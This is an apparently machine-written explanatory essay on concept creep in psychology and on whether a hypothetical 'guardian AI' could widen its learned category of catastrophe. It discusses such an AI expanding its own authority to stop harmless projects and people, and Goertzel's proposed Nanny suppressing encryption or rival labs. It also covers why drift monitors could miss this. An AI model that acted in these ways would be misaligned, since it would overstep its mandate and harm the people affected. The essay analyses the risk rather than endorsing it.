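# Concept creep in definitions of harm and threat, and whether an AI's learned category of catastrophe could widen in the same way

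## How a protective AI depends on its category of catastrophe

Concept creep is the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. The psychologist Nick Haslam described it in 2016, arguing that the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had come to cover milder events and new kinds of events. An AI system that sorts events into dangerous and harmless also has a concept of danger, at least in a thin sense. It learns that concept from examples and human feedback rather than from a full written definition, and its developers keep retraining it. The concept might widen over the years as "trauma" did, but this is a hypothesis, and it might just as well stay the same or narrow.

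Whether a learned category widens matters little for a spam filter, but it would matter a great deal for an AI with the authority to act worldwide against whatever falls inside its category.

### The guardian AI

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI with authority to prevent catastrophes and nothing more. Nobody has built one, but people have proposed similar systems for a quarter of a century. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would serve as the underlying operating system for the whole Solar System. It would leave people alone until one of them tried to abuse or attack another. People could do anything with the matter they owned, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an error message. Yudkowsky wanted a single system because he thought that, among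 many independent superintelligences, an aggressor would turn up sooner or later.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a less intelligent AI with a broader remit. His AI Nanny would be somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would delay the Singularity (runaway technological change driven by superhuman AI) while humanity worked out how to go through it safely, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its goals would go well beyond protection and include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Another goal would be to prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. This might apply to strong encryption, which makes surveillance harder, or to a rival laboratory.

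The guardian has a much shorter list of goals, but the limits on what it may do depend entirely on the word "catastrophe". An AI with authority to prevent catastrophes may do what its category of catastrophe allows, so if the category widens, its authority widens too, without anyone amending the mandate. Goertzel gave his Nanny a strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals. That inhibition protects the wording of the goals, but it doesn't fix which events the AI takes the wording to cover. The worry doesn't depend on the AI wanting power, an idea Goertzel dismissed as a projection of human psychology. Whether widening requires a goal-directed agent at all is a separate question.

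Asked how anyone could specify the goals precisely enough to rule out a later misreading, Goertzel called it a tough problem "without a perfect solution". Yudkowsky, more hopeful, thought a properly built AI would be sensitive to what its programmers *meant*, and would share enough of the background that people use when they recognise unfriendly behaviour. Such an AI would have no serious problem with its category of catastrophe, but then giving it a narrow remit would save its builders very little work. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised this objection to Goertzel's plan. According to the summary on LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page, they argued that a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI.

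### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

A learned category, such as "threat", is the set of cases that a trained system treats as belonging to it. Training determines this set, and any written definition plays only a part. The standard way to model such a category comes from signal detection theory. The system gives every event a score for how threatening it looks, and counts the event as a threat if the score is above a threshold. A false alarm is a harmless event that the system counts as a threat, and a miss is a real threat that it does not. The base rate is the share of all events that are real threats.

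Suppose a guardian AI evaluates 100,000 events, of which 100 are real threats, a base rate of 0.1%. Harmless events score 0 on average and real threats score 3. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie within one point of the group's average.

With the threshold at 2, the system catches 84 of the 100 real threats and raises about 2,270 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 28 is real. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the catches to 98 and the false alarms to about 15,850, so one alarm in 163 is real. Each of the 14 extra catches comes with about a thousand more false alarms, and each of those is a harmless project, shipment or person that the guardian may now stop.

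*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) points out that as long as the two curves overlap, a decision maker cannot move the threshold to reduce misses without increasing false alarms. Better evidence would help because it pushes the curves apart. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes how well the evidence separates two states of the world from how cautiously the decision maker sets the threshold. A system can become quicker to flag threats without getting worse at telling them from non-threats, and vice versa.

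The example simplifies real systems. A chat model that refuses some requests and grants others may have no explicit score inside it, only a tendency to refuse that an observer can treat as a score. The example also assumes that scores follow bell curves. Real threats are so rare that nearly all the alarms come from the far tail of the harmless curve, so if harmless events produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts, there will be more false alarms than these figures show.

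### Where the threshold ought to sit

There is a best threshold, given some costs. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = d/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d

The threshold c is measured upwards from the average score of harmless events, and d is the distance between the two averages, which is 3 in the example. The base rate is p, so (1 − p)/p is the number of harmless events for each real threat, here 999, and ln is the natural logarithm. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to act against a harmless event than to leave it alone, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to let a real threat through than to catch it.

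The formula follows from Lynn and colleagues' expected-value equation, which adds up the payoffs of the four possible outcomes (a catch, a miss, a false alarm, a harmless event left alone), each weighted by how often it happens. Raising the threshold slightly prevents a few false alarms but misses a few more real threats. At the best threshold, the gain and the loss cancel, so the height of the real-threat curve divided by the height of the harmless curve equals (1 − p)/p times the cost ratio. For these bell curves, the ratio of heights at c is e raised to the power (dc − d²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for c gives the formula.

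Lynn and colleagues give an everyday example of someone who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. It rains on half the days, the two mistakes are equally bad, and the chance of rain judged from the sky averages 60% on rainy days and 40% on dry days. The logarithm is then log 1, which is 0, so the threshold falls midway, at 50%, matching their own calculation.

For a guardian, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If the two were equally bad, the best threshold in the running example would be 3.8, and the system would catch 21 threats and raise about 7 false alarms. The best threshold falls to 2 if a miss is about 220 times as bad as a false alarm, and to 1 if it is about 4,500 times as bad. If a miss is a million times as bad, which does not seem unreasonable for a catastrophe, the best threshold is about −0.8. The system then catches essentially every real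 threat, but it also flags about 78,800 of the 99,900 harmless events.

The category in that case hasn't drifted. It is enormous from the start because someone put a large number into the formula, and the arithmetic is sound. A very wide category therefore does not prove creep, and anyone who wants a guardian to keep to a small part of human affairs has to care about both the cost ratio and d. With the averages 6 apart instead of 3, the same million-to-one ratio gives about 3,200 false alarms. The choice of ratio is not purely technical either. CREATE (2022), a University of Southern California centre for research on terrorism and disaster risk, says in a report on aviation security that specifying an acceptable trade-off between the two errors is "an inherently subjective value judgment".

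The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If real threats became ten times rarer and nothing else changed, it would rise by about 0.77, so a system whose threshold fell as threats grew scarce would be moving it in the wrong direction. The formula describes the best a decision maker could do, but Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adapt their thresholds to the payoffs in experiments that vary them.

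### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the guardian runs for some years at a threshold of 2, and its overseers notice that it now raises about 16,000 alarms, nearly seven times the earlier 2,360. At least three different things could explain the increase.

The threshold may have fallen from 2 to 1, or the score may have risen for one kind of event. For example, 20,000 of the harmless events might be amateur biology experiments, which used to score around 0 like everything else and now, after some retraining, score around 2.5. Or the system may be unchanged, and the world may have become far more dangerous.

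| What changed | Real threats | Caught | False alarms | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 2) | 100 | 84 | 2,270 | 2,360 |
| Threshold fell to 1 | 100 | 98 | 15,850 | 15,950 |
| Score rose by 2.5 for 20,000 harmless events | 100 | 84 | 15,650 | 15,730 |
| Real threats became commoner | 16,700 | 14,050 | 1,900 | 15,950 |

The three cases look the same in the last column but differ greatly in the others. In the more dangerous world, about 88% of the alarms are real, and the guardian is working as intended. With the lower threshold, fewer than 1% are real, though the guardian catches 14 threats that it used to miss. With the higher scores for amateur biology, it catches no additional threats.

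The remedies differ too. A fallen threshold can be raised again, but when the amateur biologists' experiments score nearly as high as real threats, the scoring itself has to be repaired. Getting false alarms back down to 2,270 by moving the threshold alone would mean raising it to about 3.7, and the system would then catch only 24 of every 100 real threats.

A falling threshold lets in weaker cases of every kind, which resembles what Haslam calls vertical expansion, in which a concept comes to cover milder cases of the same kind. A rising score for amateur biology resembles his horizontal expansion, in which a concept comes to cover new kinds of case. The match is loose because the score combines severity and probability in one number, so a certain but small harm and an unlikely but huge one can both score 1.5.

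### Category drift and concept drift

Concept drift is a long-standing term in machine learning that mostly means something different from concept creep. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(X, y), where X is what the system sees and y is the correct answer. The "concept" is that distribution, which is a property of the data. They distinguish virtual drift, a change in which inputs turn up, from real drift, a change in p(y|X), the correct answer for a given input. A change in how common each answer is, as in the table's last row, also counts as concept drift. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), the name sometimes covers only real drift.

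*Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) applies the same definitions to attack detection. Here, real drift might mean that a pattern of network traffic that used to be harmless now indicates an intrusion, so a system that doesn't change will misclassify it.

Category drift is a change over time in what a system's learned category covers, which can happen even if the world stays the same. A system whose category has drifted can give opposite verdicts on the same amateur experiment in two different years, though the true danger is unchanged. The closest technical relative is what *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls criterion drift, which is caused by the algorithm's own choices rather than by the data. According to that paper, criterion drift affects the learning process in the same way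 as real concept drift, which may be why people confuse the two.

The usual detectors for concept drift would only partly catch category drift. Most of them, Cerqueira and colleagues explain, track a model's error rate and raise a flag when it worsens, which requires correct answers to compare against. A guardian's correct answers will usually arrive late, because once it shuts down an experiment, it is hard to find out whether the experiment would have ended in disaster. When answers arrive late, engineers fall back on monitoring the inputs or the distribution of the model's predictions. But a monitor on the guardian's predictions would raise a flag in all three changed rows of the table, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Slow change is a separate problem. The framework that Cerqueira and colleagues built tests detectors on abrupt drift and on gradual drift, in which an old pattern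 and a new one coexist for a while. It leaves out incremental drift, in which one pattern evolves continuously, as it would in concept creep.

### Creep and warranted expansion

Some widening of the category is right. A list of possible catastrophes from 1930 would have left out nuclear war, and an AI that still relied on it would not guard against that threat. Yudkowsky warned against "blindly following a definition that has outlived the intent of the programmers", and he gave an example in which conduct changes but the aim does not. On an imaginary planet, two factions fight over whether cars should keep to the left or the right. A friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side led to fewer accidents, and would switch if the facts changed.

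Expansion is warranted when a category widens because the new or milder cases share what made the old ones count. In the running example, we can check this, at least in principle. The higher score for amateur biology is warranted if those 20,000 experiments have become more likely to end in catastrophe. The drop in the threshold from 2 to 1 is warranted only if the odds that an event is a real threat, multiplied by the relative cost of a miss, have risen about twentyfold. If neither the odds nor the relative cost has changed much, the drop is creep. If threats had multiplied as in the last row of the table, with the relative cost of a miss still about 220, the formula would give a threshold of about 0.2, and keeping the old threshold would be a mistake.

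The check is harder outside the example, because people disagree about what made the old cases count. If they counted because a great many people died, then a famine belongs in the category and a stolen election does not. If they counted because the damage could never be undone, then the extinction of a language might belong, and so might a dictatorship too stable to fall. A sensible person could defend either criterion, and the choice changes how much of the world a protective AI would police. An AI that moved gradually from the first criterion to the second could describe every step as a better understanding of its task, and it might be right about some of them.

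Goertzel did provide for such disputes by giving his Nanny a mandate to stay open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals. But the Nanny would weigh those suggestions using the same learned categories the humans were disputing, and Goertzel granted that it might misinterpret this mandate too.

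## Concept creep in psychology and the evidence for it

Psychologists have already had to ask whether the widening of ordinary human concepts reflects better understanding or something less respectable. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) supported his claim about the six concepts mostly with case studies of how researchers had redefined each one, plus counts of how often the words appeared in books. Most of the measurement came later, much of it from his own group at the University of Melbourne, and some of it contradicted his claim.

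*The Creeping Concept of Trauma* (Haslam and McGrath, 2020) describes how "abuse" spread from physical maltreatment to emotional maltreatment and neglect, and "addiction" from dependence on substances to compulsive gambling, shopping and gaming. "Prejudice" once meant blatant bigotry and now includes biases people don't know they have. "Mental disorder" broadened with successive editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnostic criteria. We can trace the definitions of the other two concepts, bullying and trauma, one change at a time.

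### Bullying and trauma

When psychologists took up "bullying" in the 1970s, they meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. In *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) describe how researchers dropped the requirements of intention, repetition and unequal power, so that a person could bully without meaning to, a single incident could count, and the target could be an equal or even a superior. These are vertical expansions. The concept also expanded horizontally, from the playground to the office, from face-to-face intimidation to online messages, and from threats to shunning.

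No step is very large, and a reasonable researcher could defend most of them. But someone who accepted all of them might have to say that a clerk who accidentally leaves her boss off one email has bullied him.

"Trauma" has a longer history. The German pathologist Georg Eduard von Rindfleisch wrote in 1884 that trauma, in its broadest sense, was any external attack that forcibly altered the physical or chemical composition of the body. Around the end of the century, Sigmund Freud and Pierre Janet extended the idea to injuries of the mind. Haslam and McGrath class this extension by analogy as horizontal. The new sense spread slowly. The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, uses "trauma" and related words 76 times, almost always about head injuries.

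The third edition of the DSM, published in 1980, introduced post-traumatic stress disorder and a formal test of what counted as a traumatic event. The event had to be "outside the range of usual human experience", and the patient had to have gone through it directly. Rape, combat, natural disasters and car accidents typically qualified, while bereavement, chronic illness and marital conflict did not. The 1987 revision added events that had happened to friends or relatives. That revision and the 1994 edition put less weight on how extreme the event was and more on how much it distressed the person. The 1994 edition also allowed people to qualify through events that had happened to strangers. Haslam and McGrath call that an oversight, and the fifth edition corrected it in 2013. They cite a 2001 study by Breslau and Kessler in which 89.6% of Americans counted as trauma survivors under the definition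 then in force.

Haslam and McGrath think the psychiatrists' revisions were well reasoned and reflected evidence about which events produce post-traumatic symptoms. If combat counted as trauma because it left people with those symptoms, and learning of a relative's violent death leaves people with the same symptoms, then including it would be a warranted expansion of the category. In the best-known case of concept creep, at least some of the widening may therefore have come from psychiatrists applying a constant standard to better evidence.

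Distinguishing vertical from horizontal creep also takes some judgement. Haslam and McGrath count second-hand trauma as vertical because the person is less directly involved. They count "cultural trauma", in which people suffer from what happened to their group generations earlier, as horizontal, though they grant that the two kinds of trauma look rather alike.

### What might drive the widening

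Haslam attributes concept creep mainly to Western societies becoming more sensitive to harm. Haslam and McGrath support this explanation with a study by Wheeler and colleagues, who tracked five families of moral words in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. Words about harm and care declined slowly for most of the century and rose steeply from about 1980, and no other family showed a rise that fits the timing of concept creep. The match in timing is suggestive, but much else changed in the 1980s.

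A single AI has no culture, but its training affects how much worse it treats missing a catastrophe than raising a false alarm. This weighting works like sensitivity to harm, and each round of training might increase it. People would still cause the increase, either through the feedback they give or because their own widening definitions get into the training data.

Other causes of concept creep need people who stand to gain from it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "opprobrium entrepreneurs" for activists who deliberately redraw a definition to stigmatise behaviour that people used to tolerate. In psychiatry, Haslam and colleagues list professional bodies, the pharmaceutical and insurance industries, consumer organisations and political forces among the influences that have extended the field's reach. I see no close counterpart to these in an AI working alone, which has no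 public to persuade and earns no fees. Activists or companies could lobby the people who write its guidelines, but then society would be widening the definition and the AI would be adopting it. An AI that enlarged its category to give itself more to do would resemble a profession that enlarges its field, but it would first have to want more to do, which category drift doesn't require.

Haslam suggested, drawing on Steven Pinker's work on the decline of violence, that as severe harms became less common, people began to apply the old concepts to milder ones. When violent bigotry declined, for example, "racism" came to include subtler attitudes. Unlike the other proposed causes, rarity could widen the concepts of one person judging a long series of cases, without any influence from society. In experiments by David Levari and colleagues, people did widen their categories as clear examples became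 scarce. Rarity is therefore the proposed cause that carries over most directly to a machine that judges cases one after another.

Frequent use is a last possible cause of concept creep. Haslam and McGrath cite work in computational linguistics which found that frequent words tend to have more meanings. The more people say "trauma", the more situations they apply it to, and those situations become part of what the word means. Speakers learn the wider meaning from one another and use the word more. Something similar could happen to an AI only if its verdicts became part of its training. Otherwise, classing one shipment as a threat would not affect how it classes the next.

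### What happened to the words

According to the University of Melbourne's *What is trauma?*, books now mention trauma six times as often as they did half a century ago, and psychology articles mention it 25 times as often. But a word can become more common without its meaning broadening, so these increases alone can't establish concept creep.

Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, tried to measure meaning directly. They collected 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals and tested five words: "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma". For each decade from the 1980s, they sampled 50 sentences that contained the word. They converted the words around it in each sentence into a vector, or list of numbers, and calculated the average similarity between the 50 vectors. Less similar vectors mean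 the word is being used more broadly. They repeated the sampling ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

"Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s. "Trauma", whose frequency had risen most steeply, had stayed about as broad, and "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat. A second method tracked which words were most closely associated with each of the five. "Addiction" moved away from "narcotic" and towards "gaming" and "smartphone", and "trauma" moved from "physical" towards "psychological". Some of this is a shift in meaning more than a broadening, since a word can lose old associations as it gains new ones. All five words changed most between the 1980s and the 1990s and progressively less after that. If human concept creep reinforced itself without limit, one would expect the change to speed up.

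Later papers from the same group make stronger claims about trauma than this one did. Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023), in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, cite the 2019 study as showing that the word's contexts became more diverse, but the study's conclusion does not say that. Subsequent analyses do report that "trauma" broadened, both in journals and, less strikingly, in general American text. Whether an analysis finds broadening probably depends on the settings of the method. Vylomova and colleagues called their results preliminary in some respects and said that the choice of settings needed more work.

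Diversity of contexts mainly tests horizontal expansion. To test vertical expansion, Baes and colleagues built a severity index. They collected every word within five places of "trauma" in 825,628 abstracts from 1970 to 2017, and looked up ordinary readers' ratings of how unpleasant and how emotionally intense each word was. Both ratings run from 1 to 9, so their sum runs from 2 to 18. "Murder" scores 14.8 and "calm" scores 4.8. (The paper's worked examples are a point lower because of an error in reversing the pleasantness scale, which would shift every score equally and not affect the trend.) The average score of the words around "trauma" fell over the period, as the theory predicts, and the fall may be linked to the growing frequency of "trauma".

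In *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) then applied the same index to "anxiety" and "depression" and got the opposite result. Critics had long complained that people now say "depression" for ordinary sadness, so Xiao and colleagues predicted that the neighbouring words would become milder. They used the psychology abstracts and a second collection of more than 500 million words of American books, magazines, news and speech, from which they removed texts that mentioned the Great Depression. For both words, in both collections, the neighbouring words grew more severe between 1970 and 2018. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in the psychology abstracts, where time accounted for 73% of the variation in the yearly score, compared with 15% for "depression" in the abstracts and 13% for "anxiety" in the second collection.

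The likely reason is that words such as "disorder" and "symptom" appeared near "anxiety" more and more often. "Disorder" scores 10.1, well above the average of 7.9. This is a weakness of the index, because a student who calls her exam nerves an "anxiety disorder" is applying a clinical concept to a mild case, yet the index records an increase in severity. So the result doesn't rule out vertical creep, but the test didn't support the researchers' own prediction. The fall for "trauma" might also partly reflect a growing number of bland research words around it. Baes and colleagues also ran their test on nouns alone, which should reduce the problem, but nouns can be bland too.

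*Semantic Shifts in Mental Health-Related Concepts* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2023) extended the approach to a larger set of terms in both academic and general text. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) summarizes this line of work and describes the findings on vertical expansion as mixed for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma.

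### Whether diagnosis has loosened

Word counts cannot show whether people would now classify the same case differently, but psychiatric diagnosis allows a direct test. In *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder* (2016), Haslam argued that the concept of mental disorder had spread through successive editions of the DSM in "an ever-expanding vortex". To test this, Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, gathered 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same group of patients under two consecutive editions at the same time. Each comparison gives a risk ratio, which is the number of people who qualify under the newer criteria divided by the number who qualify under the older. If 100 people met the old definition and 120 met the new one, the ratio is 1.2.

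*Kaleidoscope* (2020), a column in the British Journal of Psychiatry, reports an average of 1.0 across 476 ratios comparing diagnosis rates under two editions of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). As a whole, the criteria became neither looser nor stricter between the third edition in 1980 and the fifth in 2013. If each of the manual's three revisions in that period had let in 10% more people, the cumulative increase would have been about 33%. Some disorders did expand, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism, and certain eating and substance use disorders. In Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, the researchers added that the manual had also grown by including disorders that earlier editions did not recognise. This is horizontal expansion, which studies comparing one disorder across two editions aren't designed to detect.

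Haslam and colleagues concede that the result contrasts with earlier analyses of the criteria themselves. *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, for example, classed each change to the criteria for 81 disorders by whether more or fewer people could theoretically qualify. I would put more weight on the evidence from patients. A criterion can look looser on paper and admit hardly anyone new, because most people who meet it already met the old one.

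The design also avoids a problem from the earlier example, where the guardian's overseers couldn't tell whether a jump in alarms meant a changed system or a more dangerous world. Fabiano and Haslam kept the patients fixed and changed only the criteria, so any difference had to come from the criteria.

The result is less reassuring about a learned category. The DSM is a written list of criteria that committees revise in public, and it held roughly steady. Haslam and McGrath believe that the ideas of laypeople and public institutions have often changed more than the official definitions. One American government agency, for example, defines trauma to include any set of circumstances that a person experiences as emotionally harmful. Most people learn what "trauma" means from hearing others use it, and have never read the criteria. A system that learns "threat" from examples seems more like these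 people than like a committee revising written criteria.

### Who holds broad concepts

Other studies compare people instead of decades. For *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) wrote 66 short stories about borderline cases and kept 40, ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, a woman automatically clutches her purse when she sees two African American men walking towards her. In another, a fifteen-year-old whose family has moved for his father's job struggles to make friends. Respondents rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed that the first story was an example of prejudice and the second an example of trauma.

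People who understood one concept broadly tended to understand the others broadly. Among the 350 Americans in the first study, the correlations between concepts ran from 0.29 to 0.47, so breadth in one concept accounted for roughly 8% to 22% of the variation in another. Haslam and colleagues report that a general habit of drawing categories widely doesn't explain these correlations, and they interpret them as a sign that sensitivity to harm underlies breadth in all the concepts. Across three studies, broader concepts had weak to moderate associations with political liberalism, harm-based morality, concern for others, being female and a tendency to negative emotion.

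Age made no difference to how broad people's concepts were, although McGrath and Haslam had predicted that older people would hold narrower concepts because they had learned them before the creep took place. Either people of all ages keep updating their concepts together, or everyday concepts have changed less than the theory implies. We can't tell which from a survey taken at one moment.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *Why Concepts Creep to the Left* (2016) developed a point that Haslam had made briefly, arguing that creep had happened primarily to concepts related to a left-liberal moral agenda. But this pattern may partly reflect which concepts were sampled. Haslam chose six from academic psychology, and a list drawn from police reports or sermons might look different. Harper, Purser and Baguley's *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* (2022) tested this by asking about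 categories that matter more to conservatives, and found evidence of symmetry, with some exceptions, for sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility. Like the vignette studies, it measured how broad people's concepts are, so it cannot show that conservative concepts have widened over time. Still, terrorism is much closer than microaggressions to what a guardian AI would have to judge.

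Concepts of wrongdoing can also shrink. Niemi and Young (2016), in *Justice and the Moral Lexicon*, recall that the Democratic senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned in 1993 of "defining deviancy down", meaning that Americans had begun to normalize conduct they once condemned. Xiao and colleagues point out that a concept could come to exclude its milder cases, but that this would be contraction, not creep, under Haslam's definition. A theory based only on concepts that grew cannot show how often concepts shrink.

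### Whether the widening is good

Haslam describes both benefits and harms of concept creep. A broader concept of mental disorder lets people get treatment for suffering that doctors used to dismiss, and a broader concept of bullying lets employees challenge a domineering boss. But people may also come to see ordinary unhappiness as illness, punish minor offences too harshly, and think of themselves as victims with little power to change their situation. Haslam did not expect much of a reaction, telling McBain (2022) in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war* that "random academic psychologists don't expect to have big impacts".

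Haidt's reading is more critical. He and Greg Lukianoff had been trying to explain why an expansive sense of student fragility had spread so fast on American campuses, along with trigger warnings and the idea of microaggressions. They had blamed protective parenting since the 1980s and changes in federal law that pressed universities to police speech. Haidt thought concept creep was a large missing piece of the explanation. Haidt (2016) notes in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* that he and Haslam nevertheless went on to write a Guardian article together on campus censorship.

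Cikara (2016), in *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment*, defends expansion, mainly of the concept of prejudice, and disputes the claim that it reduces people's agency. People who can't tell whether a remark was prejudiced are left anxious and tend to avoid such encounters. Once they have a name for what happened, they are more likely to be angry, and anger motivates collective action. A name also helps well-meaning offenders and bystanders see what went wrong, and it can give people access to institutional help, as when an insurer covers a milder condition only once it is classified as a disorder. Cikara grants that expansion has drawbacks. Most of her evidence comes from related research on uncertainty, emotion and collective action, and very little of it tests the effects of widening a concept.

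Cikara also doubts that wide concepts dilute severe cases, pointing out that people who call cerulean "blue" are no less likely to call navy blue. Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, tested a closely related worry in five experiments with 1,819 Americans. Participants learned about marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and then judged how serious that kind of harm was. Xiao and colleagues summarise the experimental work as showing that a broadened meaning of "trauma" can lead people to judge trauma less severe and less important to society. So Cikara may be right that people still recognise severe cases, even if they come to take that kind of harm less seriously in general.

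Evidence about the effects of concept creep settles only part of this dispute. Haslam and colleagues describe research in which people with broader concepts of mental illness had more favourable attitudes to seeking help. Some readers will take this as a sign that a barrier to care is coming down, and others as a sign of coming overdiagnosis. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, a 2025 philosophy paper, starts from the sociologists Miles and Brown, who traced how "racism" came to mean any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, whether or not anyone intends it, rather than a belief in the natural superiority of some races. Whether this change is concept creep depends on whether the old cases were wrong because of the belief or because of the exclusion, which a corpus study cannot determine.

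When people hear "trauma" applied to a house move, they can take the word less seriously and respond mildly. This dilution worries Dakin and colleagues, but in a guardian AI it would be a kind of safeguard. A guardian with one set of powers for everything it classes as a catastrophe would respond to a marginal case as it would to a real catastrophe, unless its builders had also made the response depend on severity.

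## How people's categories widen when threats become rare

Psychologists have proposed several causes of concept creep, and rarity is the easiest to test in a laboratory. An experimenter can show people a long series of cases, make the clear ones scarce partway through, and see whether people start to judge the borderline ones differently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues ran seven studies of this kind for *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They found that people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare, and called this prevalence-induced concept change.

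Some categories should widen when clear examples become rare. When yellow bananas run short, a shopper should count speckled ones as ripe. But a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen, and a radiologist shouldn't start classifying healthy tissue as tumours because real ones have become rare. The category of catastrophe should also stay fixed, since a shipment of chemicals is no more dangerous because the other shipments that month were harmless.

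### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first study, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 coloured dots. A dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The colours ran in 100 small steps from very purple to very blue. Among the first 200 dots, half came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for some students, but for the others it dropped to 40%, then 28%, then 16%, and stayed at 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

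Levari and colleagues compared students' answers to the first 200 dots with their answers to the last 200. Students who saw a steady mix answered almost identically both times. Students who saw blue become rare began calling many dots in the middle of the range blue, though they had earlier judged such dots not blue. Answers for dots at the two ends of the range changed little.

A later study replaced the dots with 800 computer-generated faces, which ranged in 60 steps from not very threatening to very threatening, as rated by earlier participants. The 48 students judged whether each person was a threat. As the share of faces from the threatening half fell on the same schedule, from 50% to 6%, the students began to call faces threats that they had earlier judged harmless.

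People judge colours and faces at a glance, so the last study used written cases with no time limit. In it, 84 students acted as ethics board reviewers and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The experimenters had used online raters' scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ethical proposal, participants would list the cities they most wanted to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant described as a remedy for itching that actually causes it. An unethical one involved licking frozen faeces. Unethical proposals made up a third of the first 96 and about 4% of the last 72. As unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

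The size of the shift is less clear. The 2018 paper presents it as pairs of curves and as coefficients from a statistical model. These show that the groups diverged, but not how many steps the boundary moved. In a pilot for a later set of experiments, the comparable shift had an effect size of 0.6, which psychologists conventionally call medium.

In all seven studies, the cases varied along a single scale. Even the research proposals, which differed in content, were ordered by how ethical raters had found them. Students could therefore widen a category to include milder cases, for example by counting a neutral face as threatening, which is Haslam's vertical expansion. They had no opportunity to include a new kind of case, so the experiments don't show whether rarity could lead people to do that.

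### Warnings, instructions and money

Four further studies with dots tested how robust the shift was, and two of them gave students a reason or a means to resist it. In one, the experimenters told 39 students in advance exactly how the number of blue dots would change. Those who heard that blue dots would become less common widened their category anyway. Perhaps the warning helped little because they still had to judge the color of each dot.

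In another experiment, some of the 91 students were told to answer the same way if they saw a dot again. Some of these students were also told that the five most consistent participants would win $10 each. Every group that saw blue dots become rare shifted its judgments. The statistical model estimates the gap between each group and the students who saw a steady mix at about 22 with no instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the prize. The instruction alone therefore seems, if anything, to have widened the gap, while the gap with both the instruction and the prize was about 30% smaller than with neither. The prize was small, so the result doesn't show how a professional would do with a career at stake. It does suggest that trying to be consistent isn't enough to prevent the shift, probably because people have no fixed record of their earlier standard.

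The shift also occurs when the change is abrupt. For one group of students, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in a single step after the 200th dot. These students' judgments shifted about as much as those of students who saw a gradual decline.

### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, offers an explanation. According to the theory, people judge a case by comparing it with others they have seen, in two ways at once.

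Suppose a security officer scores events from 0 to 100 for how threatening they look. The first comparison is with the range. If the lowest score she has seen is 0 and the highest is 100, an event that scores 40 is 40% of the way up. The second comparison is with the rank, meaning the share of the events she has seen that scored lower. Her judgement is a weighted average of the two, and with equal weights it is

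judgement = ½ × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + ½ × (share of events seen that scored lower)

She flags the event if the result is above one half.

When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the two comparisons always agree, so her boundary is 50. An event that scores 40, for example, is 40% of the way up the range and above 40% of the other events, so its judgement is 0.4 and she lets it pass.

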